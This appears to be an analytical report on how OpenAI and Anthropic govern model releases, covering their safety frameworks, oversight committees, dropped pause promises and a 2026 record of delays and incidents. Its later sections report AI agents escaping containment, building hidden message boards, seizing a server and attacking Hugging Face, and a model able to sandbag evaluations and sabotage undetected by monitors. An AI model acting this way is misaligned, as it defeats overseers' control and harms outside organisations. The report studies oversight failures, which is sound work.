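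Fried and Reiter argue that Novo Nordisk is a poor comparison for another reason. Its foundation's mission largely agrees with investors' interests, so severe conflict is unlikely. They say the same of the Hershey Trust and its chocolate company. Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but they have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it.

Novo Nordisk also needs drug regulators' approval to sell a new medicine, and they might catch a danger that its foundation overlooked. No comparable agency approves most AI models, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers may have to check for dangers that Novo Nordisk's foundation can leave to regulators.

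### Is amoral drift inevitable?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns that pressure from superstakeholders may make the drift towards profit inevitable. These are employees and suppliers who hold large stakes because a young AI company, unable to pay them enough in cash, pays them partly in stock. Salaried employees and ordinary creditors usually want a company to be stable, but owning stock gives superstakeholders a reason to take risks.

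An engineer with a salary of $500,000 and stock worth $10 million would gain $1 million, or two years' pay, from a release that raised the share price by 10%. If the company collapsed, she would lose the stock but could quickly find another well-paid job. She may therefore favour a riskier strategy than a colleague who has only a salary and few other job offers.

The chapter suggests giving employees more stock if the company meets safety goals and less if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board whose commitment to safety has already weakened could set easy targets. The chapter prefers to have an outside body similar to Anthropic's Trust judge the results. Another problem is that employees usually receive such stock within about three years, while some harms might take decades to appear.

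The chapter's other suggestion is to borrow money on unusual terms and use it to pay people who would otherwise want stock. A company might not have to repay a bond if it met its social goals, or its debt might turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission. According to the chapter, too few investors would buy such debt from a private company. Anthropic can now sell securities to the general public, and Dario Amodei has said he would like to borrow at some point, so the company could try issuing debt of this kind.

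Employees can also use their power in favour of safety. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns founded Anthropic, and the threat of similar departures could make managers postpone a dangerous release. Owning stock makes employees less likely to threaten to leave, though those who have pledged much of their stock to charity have less to lose personally.

*The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper by Andrew Goldblatt of the University of California, Los Angeles, whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, offers some evidence that shareholdings do not inevitably lead a company to put profit first. Goldblatt argues that Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense's demands in a confrontation in February 2026, at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. Anthropic took that risk even though its employees and suppliers held plenty of its stock. Goldblatt attributes the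 difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to its corporate form.

Even overseers who resist the drift may achieve little if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without such overseers will take any profitable opportunity these companies turn down.

"Inevitable" therefore seems too strong, but Goldblatt's example is only modestly reassuring. It involved a public dispute that a leader could recognise as a test of principle, and a different leader might have acted differently. Goldblatt himself warns that commercial pressure can continue for years without triggering any formal check. A company might cut a week of testing from one release and another week from the next, and each cut could look reasonable to the board. To notice the overall decline, overseers would need to compare testing times and safety budgets over several years,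 as well as judge each release.

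## Who decides whether a model is released

Overseers can judge only the release decisions that reach them, and other people shape those decisions first. Testers measure what the model can do, a safety group considers whether its safeguards are good enough, and a manager approves the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe this process in a safety framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

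A reader can trace a release by starting with the test results and identifying, at each later step, who recommends, who decides, who can overrule the decision and what must happen if safeguards are missing. The reader can then compare this written procedure with what the company has disclosed about a real release. The verbs in the procedure matter because a committee that must approve a release can stop it by doing nothing, while one that may review a release has to find out about it in time and then act.

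### OpenAI's route from test to launch

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each kind of capability has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, this means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new forms of attack given only a broad goal.

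A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. The route to launch has five stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI's staff, who write a Capabilities Report | Results that suggest a level |
| Setting the level | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Level reached, level not reached, or more tests |
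| Judging safeguards | SAG, using a Safeguards Report | Recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Launch decision | The chief executive or someone he designates | Approves or rejects the release |
| Oversight | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Lets the decision stand, requires safeguards or halts the release |

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises OpenAI's management and is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Its members depend on management, which appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and management can decide without it.

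Suppose the SAG thinks a High model's safeguards are too weak and recommends two more months of work. The chief executive may not knowingly release a High model with inadequate safeguards, but he can disagree with the SAG about whether they are adequate and approve the launch. Only the SSC or the board could then stop the release. OpenAI must document the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, which makes it harder to ignore the SAG quietly.

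The release process also depends on having enough people to do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded in July 2026 the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### What the SSC can do

Under the framework, the SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and demand information from management, but the board has the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, when it had one board, and the text does not reflect the restructuring six months later.

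The restructuring agreements go further by letting the SSC itself require safeguards, including a halt to a release. They also matter more than the framework if the two conflict, because OpenAI can rewrite the framework on its own but needs the California attorney general's consent to end the memorandum.

It is less clear whether the SSC must approve every release or can only intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls its authority an effective approval right. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for data before "final review" had caused delays on other occasions. His testimony suggests that the committee regularly reviews models before launch, which would make its power much stronger in practice. But the framework does not include this step, and managers could presumably drop an informal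 practice more easily than a written rule.

The SSC would also find it hard to check the technical evidence on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help oversee the business. It can refuse to approve a report that looks incomplete, but it is less likely to notice that testers left out an important experiment.

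### A second, narrower framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Not For Private Gain describes the new document as a weakened version that casts doubt on the promises it leaves out.

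| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Risks outside both biology and cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Use inside OpenAI | Covers important internal agents and Critical models in development | Covers some cases in which a model might evade oversight |
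| Highest level of capability | Development stops until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No automatic stop to development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release needs it and it is feasible | OpenAI may arrange it |

The new framework is narrower in the ways that matter most before a release, but it covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. Its highest tier for cybersecurity has almost the same definition as the Critical level. Not For Private Gain also objects that the new framework omits the SAG's responsibility for setting levels and judging safeguards. This objection is weaker because OpenAI mentions the SAG's recommendations and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes release decisions.

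A more serious problem is that the two documents differ in legal force. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, but apparently not if it breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

The two frameworks also have different rules for changes. Management decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the SAG. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer document and must present important ones to the SSC "for oversight". It must also publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The SSC can therefore expect to hear if the newer document is weakened, but this wording doesn't require the SSC's approval.

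### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. It went from a warning to a release in 27 days:

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.
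- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold. The company promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** Astra went first to selected organisations in an access programme called Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received its most advanced cybersecurity functions.

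The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

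The evidence on safeguards was more mixed. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve, though OpenAI had other protections, including classifiers that screen for misuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would go after forbidden targets, using scenarios modelled on the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Sol did so in 56% of those tests and Astra in none.

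OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately perform badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. A careful decision-maker could accept that argument, but would have to trust alignment tests even as the model was getting better at hiding what it was doing.

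It is unclear who that decision-maker was, because OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its four posts and did not mention the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive's part in the decision. Under the framework, the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive or his designee decides on the launch, but the posts do not confirm that this happened. They also do not show whether the SSC asked for the delay, approved the release or only received a report.

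Astra is therefore good evidence that OpenAI slowed a commercially important model and limited its most dangerous functions. It does little to show that the nonprofit's powers caused those decisions, because managers might have made them without an SSC, especially a few weeks after a public security failure.

### Has OpenAI revised its rules since August?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the April 2025 version, then 17 months old, was still in force. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not produce a new version, so the text's age alone does not prove that OpenAI broke this promise.

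By 18 November OpenAI had changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated systems, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company says that these requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards.

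These are real changes to the process, but the April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest published. In the November account, OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, but under the framework the SAG reviews every release that the rules cover. The phrase could be loose drafting or could mean that managers now choose which decisions the SAG sees. A revised framework should settle this by listing the decisions that must go to each body.

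### Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

From October 2024, the policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. If they decided to release a model, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

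Under that procedure, managers notified the board of a release but did not need its consent, so a tied board vote would not have stopped the release. The Trust's influence was less direct, since it could only advise or replace directors. When Anthropic publishes a new version of the procedure, the first thing to check is whether the board must agree to a release or only be notified.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It also dropped its earlier promise to pause development, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

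If Anthropic needed three more months to finish the safeguards for a new model, its old promise would require it to wait, whatever its rivals were doing. Under the new policy, it might still wait if it believed it was a year ahead, but could continue if it believed it was a month ahead, so the decision depends partly on its estimate of its lead. That estimate is hard to make because rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

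Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will lead AI development. In its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, Anthropic ties any slowdown to an industry-wide effort, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. It also describes using AI to improve AI ("closing the loop") as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A long pause would therefore threaten Anthropic's main commercial plan as well as its influence on safety.

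Critics can reply that a promise to pause was most useful when the race was close. A company with a large lead can pause without losing its position, so promising to pause only then requires little sacrifice. If every developer reasons as Anthropic does, none will stop first, even if all would prefer to slow down together.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because the public gains little if a cautious developer pauses and a reckless one takes its customers. It might also be more honest to drop a promise than to keep one that managers would abandon under pressure. But Anthropic could have kept a stronger limit than it did. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce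 the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI would still be judging itself, but outsiders would at least know that it had used the exception.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members. According to KSL, they are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know how a company behaves when a regulator can reject its product. Neither has worked mainly in AI research, so the committee probably relies on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers for technical judgements.

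Anthropic's committee may not have the same powers as OpenAI's SSC, despite the similar name. The SSC's authority to halt a release appears in an agreement with a state attorney general, and KSL's account of Anthropic's committee includes no such authority. A board committee normally has whatever powers the full board gives it, and the board can usually take them back. Unless Anthropic's committee has an explicit right to stop a release, it is safer to assume that it advises the board and that overruling the chief executive would require four of the seven directors.

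### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's handling of Astra with this decision. It adds that Mythos's abilities led to regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon affirmed a ban on the model on the day of Astra's release.

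The restriction shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some sales of a powerful model. Semafor attributes it to the company as a whole and does not identify any role for the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. Version 3.0 was already in force, but that does not establish that the restriction was made under it, because a chief executive can restrict access to a product as an ordinary management decision.

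Both companies restricted who could use the model instead of abandoning it. This is a sensible way to handle a model that can find software flaws, because defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same help. A company also gives up less this way than by pausing, since it can keep developing the model and using it internally, so a restricted release is weaker evidence of self-restraint than stopping development.

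The most useful evidence from either company would be a dated record of what each body recommended, because it would show whether an overseer had refused a general release that managers wanted.

### How a release process can fail

#### A model reaches the threshold before the company has written the safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. At the time, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not having worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It also argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not require any particular level of confidence in the safeguards.

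Astra reached the Critical level before the update. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August, paused the work that did not meet them and continued some work that did. It could argue that this satisfied the rule because it had now specified the controls, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI improvised the measures when it needed them.

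Improvised safeguards may still be good, and OpenAI knew far more about Astra's abilities in August 2026 than it could have a year earlier. But the people who write the standard at that stage already know which safeguards are ready and how much a delay would cost, which could influence the standard they set. A better rule would require the company to publish the Critical standard when a model first reaches High. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so this rule would have given it about six months to prepare for Astra.

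#### The company changes a rule just before it would apply

A company that writes its own rules can usually relax them. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, just as models were reaching the abilities the promise was meant for. Less than two months later, it introduced Mythos, a model it considered too capable for general release. The timing does not prove that Mythos was the reason for the change, and nothing suggests that the old promise would have required a pause for it.

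OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework in August 2026 raises a similar concern, though the company said it wanted stronger protections. Outsiders should therefore compare the old and new wording instead of assuming that every late change weakens the rules. It also helps to ask whether the old rule would have stopped or delayed a model the company was already training.

One remedy is a waiting period of, say, six months before any change that weakens a safeguard takes effect, so that the change could not make it easier to release a model that was almost ready. The company would need exceptions for correcting mistakes, such as a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, and the board could approve them publicly. A waiting period would be especially useful at Anthropic, where the Trust needs time to discuss a change with directors or replace them.

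#### The rules do not cover use inside the company

A model can cause harm before anyone releases it. The Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so a committee that looked only at public launches would have reviewed them too late. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some internal use, but the newer, legally enforceable document covers much less of it.

Even the older framework has gaps. Among models rated High, it requires only those with that rating in cybersecurity to have protections against their own misconduct during large-scale internal use. A model that reached High only in AI self-improvement would need security controls, but not necessarily those protections. OpenAI does call for a report on the risk of misconduct for any High model, which should reduce the gap if the SAG takes the report seriously.

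OpenAI gives two ways to recognise the Critical level for self-improvement. The first is an AI research agent that is better than human scientists. The second is a model that has made AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A company that relied on the second test would learn only after months of faster research that it had crossed the threshold. The company might not release a model in that time, so the SSC might never use its power over releases.

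OpenAI has since narrowed the gap in practice. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and the November procedures require a safety review before any model is used internally. If a company's business plan depends on AI improving AI, as Anthropic's does, its decision to start using a model internally may matter more than its later decision to sell it, so outsiders should trace both decisions.

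### Should the law require a safety committee?

After comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, whose unusual structures they regard as full of conflicts, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. The requirement would apply to every AI start-up, including those whose founders care little about safety, and a company could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient.

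It would also make a delay less of a competitive disadvantage, because each developer could expect its rivals' committees to ask similar questions, though they might not reach the same answers.

Setting up a committee seems to be the easy part. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one, but the accounts above do not make clear what role either committee played in the releases of Astra and Mythos. A law that required only a committee might produce many part-time groups that read management's reports and approve them. It would achieve more if it also gave the committee the right to stop a release, required managers to bring it decisions about internal use, and paid for technical staff who did not report to the chief executive.

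At an ordinary start-up, investors could replace the board even if one of its committees had those powers. The proposal would therefore work best alongside protected board seats or a regulator that could ask the committee to explain its decisions.

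## What the record of delays, pauses and incidents shows

A written procedure describes who should decide on a release, but only past decisions can show whether overseers change the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed or restricted models. In 2026, both paused part of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems. It is hard to tell which of these decisions resulted from the companies' unusual governance structures.

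### When a structure deserves the credit

A decision is strong evidence for a governance structure only if it meets three conditions:

1. A special body, such as OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's Trust, made the decision or forced managers to make it.
2. Managers had wanted to do something else.
3. The company gave up something valuable, such as revenue or a lead over rivals.

The special body made no difference if managers would have delayed the model anyway. A delay that cost the company nothing is also weak evidence of what the body would do when a delay was expensive.

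A decision that meets all three conditions may still have a cause other than the company's governance structure. Bad publicity, a legal inquiry, a security failure or an upcoming stock market listing can make any board cautious. Timing helps to separate these causes from the effect of the structure. For example, a committee that stops a model before outsiders have heard of a problem cannot be reacting to bad publicity about it.

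Some invented figures illustrate why the conditions matter. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's overseers are equally likely to have real influence or none. After a widely reported security failure, a company might announce a pause 90% of the time if its overseers had influence and 80% of the time if they had none. Seeing a pause should then raise the outsider's estimate that the overseers have influence from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose a documented refusal of a release that managers wanted would become public at 30% of companies with influential overseers and at 2% of the others. Seeing such a refusal should raise the estimate from 50% to about 94%.

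Releases that went ahead despite objections also belong in the record. Companies like to announce their delays, so a list made only from announcements would make them look more cautious than they are.

### Decisions from 2022 to 2026

"Unclear" in the table means that no public account identifies the person or body that decided.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Cost to the company | Other explanations |
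|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic keeps its first model off the market | Management | Possibly the chance to launch before ChatGPT | The product may not have been ready |
| 2023–24 | OpenAI reportedly withholds computing power it promised a safety team | Management | None | Shortage of computing power |
| November 2023 | OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman | Nonprofit board | Nearly all its staff threatened to leave | Distrust of Altman, not fear of a model |
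| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o after a short period of testing | Management | None | OpenAI denies that it cut corners |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI delays two models | SSC requested it | Unknown | Managers may have agreed |
| July 2025 | OpenAI postpones an open model | Altman announced it | A few weeks | Nobody can recall an open model |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | Unclear | None | Dispute over what its rules required |
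| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear | Some sales | Security risk |
| June–July 2026 | OpenAI continues, then resumes, hacking tests | On-call staff in June; unclear in July | An attack on another company | Staff misjudged the warning signs |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Unclear | Delay and extra computing | Its own framework, publicity, a coming listing |
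| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses some tests and training | Unclear | Several weeks | Its own security failures, publicity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses frontier training for 11 days | Unclear | 11 days | Another security failure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | A planned release | Product defects, investigations, a coming listing |

Only Altman's dismissal clearly meets all three conditions, and it lasted less than a week.

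Anthropic's decision to hold back its first model may have been the most expensive in the table. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. If Claude was nearly ready in 2022, Anthropic gave up the chance to create the market that ChatGPT created. However, outsiders cannot verify the company's reasons or tell how close the model was to being a usable product. The Trust did not exist until 2023, so the decision is evidence about Anthropic's founders, not its governance structure.

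GPT-4o's launch date may have determined how much safety testing it received. Employees told *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet its May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. The dispute suggests that managers were willing to fit the testing to the launch, but it does not show that GPT-4o was dangerous, and a week of testing could have been enough for that model. OpenAI had not yet set up the SSC, and there is no sign that the nonprofit's board intervened.

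In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after the restructuring, lists Superalignment as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years.

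The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have said in early 2024 that it still had time to keep it. It lost that defence when it dissolved the team, though other staff may have continued some of the research. The nonprofit's control did not help, because nobody outside management had the specific job of making sure the team got its computing power.

The delay of OpenAI's open model, which anyone would be able to download, is a more encouraging example. Altman postponed the release for a second time in July 2025 so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. Samaa TV quotes him saying that once the model is out it "can't be pulled back", which is a good reason for caution at any company, regardless of who is on its board.

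Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI disputes this. If the watchdog is right, the company broke one of its own rules and no overseer stopped the release.

### The two delays Zico Kolter described

The best evidence that a special body has affected releases is testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, he also said that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

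Kolter testified under oath about events he knew at first hand, so his account is good evidence that the committee used its power more than once and that the company complied. The SSC therefore does more than a committee that only reads reports. His testimony also fits what he said six months earlier in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), where he described the power to request delays until the company had taken certain protective measures.

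But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. His words would fit anything from a two-day delay while staff finished a document to a two-month delay that lost OpenAI a large share of a market. The open model that Altman postponed in 2025 could have been one of the two, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear whether the delays came before or after the restructuring of October 2025. Kolter said in the 2025 interview that the restructuring agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. If both delays came before the restructuring, they show that the SSC could act under the old structure, but they are weaker evidence about the present one, with its mission-only rule.

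The lack of pushback is the hardest part to interpret. Managers may have disagreed but accepted that the committee had the final say, which would suggest strong governance. Or they may have agreed that the models needed more work, in which case the requests changed little. They may also have expected the requests and built the extra time into their plans. Kolter's testimony meets the first condition of the test but does not show whether the second and third are met.

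Kolter's position is also relevant, because an active safety committee helped OpenAI's defence in the trial. This is no reason to think his account was false, but it would have been natural for him to mention the committee's successes and say less about requests it had decided not to make.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets. It could publish the month of each request, the length of the delay, the type of risk and whether managers had recommended release.

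### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had not intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible.

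#### Early signs and decisions to continue

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed cases of unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test. They traced the activity to agents exchanging messages through a shared software server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

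The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The next day investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

One group of employees had seen the first message board in May and another had identified it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the crash either did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. They therefore treated the incident as a security weakness they could fix, and had less reason to ask whether the model itself was safe to keep testing.

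OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how far its staff were at fault. In the shorter one, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it uses "could have". Hindsight makes any warning look clearer, and security staff at a large AI company must see many strange alerts that come to nothing. But by 5 July, OpenAI's staff had evidence that the agents had taken control of an internal system, a strong reason to keep the tests closed until somebody had reviewed the earlier reports.

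#### Late discovery

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, they connected OpenAI's agents to the attack.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders do not know who decided to leave the tests unmonitored, or whether the cost of computing was part of the reason.

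#### What the SSC knew

OpenAI said in July that the review of the incident would have "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). The committee's role before the attack is unknown, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

If nobody told the committee, the failure was in the rules about what staff must report to it. If somebody told its members and they let the tests continue, they misjudged the risk. The first seems more likely, since even the leaders in charge of incident response did not have the full picture.

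The SSC's power to halt a release did not help here, because the company needed someone with the authority and information to stop a test.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and questions whether OpenAI obeyed its mission-only rule. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the rule, because the rule binds directors and there is no public evidence that a director took part in the decisions of May, June or July. There is also no evidence that staff continued the tests to make money. They seem to have misunderstood the danger, and a rule about motives cannot prevent that kind of mistake.

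David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, blames the company's culture in an essay he published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October after leaving. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his view that OpenAI works in "perpetual sprints" and finds problems by trial and error. If he is right, a board committee would have to change the daily habits of staff it rarely meets. His judgement deserves weight because he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, though the reports of his essay do not show that he took part in the decisions about these tests.

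After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

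OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. The company said it had "incurred great cost". The new controls would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, which could matter more than the two-week pause. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

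The pause therefore had a real cost, but there are at least four explanations for it besides the nonprofit's control:

- **The safety framework.** The Preparedness Framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level, which Astra might have reached.
- **Publicity.** Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, described the damage to OpenAI's reputation on 7 August, the day the company announced that it would slow work on Astra.
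- **Politics.** Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about the attack, and in a second letter Casar (2026) called its answers insufficient. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **A listing.** The day after OpenAI announced the pause, its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Another attack could have frightened investors.

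OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. If so, the framework was part of the reason for the pause, which would mean that a rule the company wrote in advance still mattered when complying with it became difficult. But the framework is management's own, so this would not show that the Foundation or the SSC had forced the pause.

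The second pause came a month later, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and restarted both on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, then repaired the previously unknown flaws they used to escape.

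The pause was thus substantive, although it also helped OpenAI's public image. On 23 September, while training was still on hold, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called for global standards and said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

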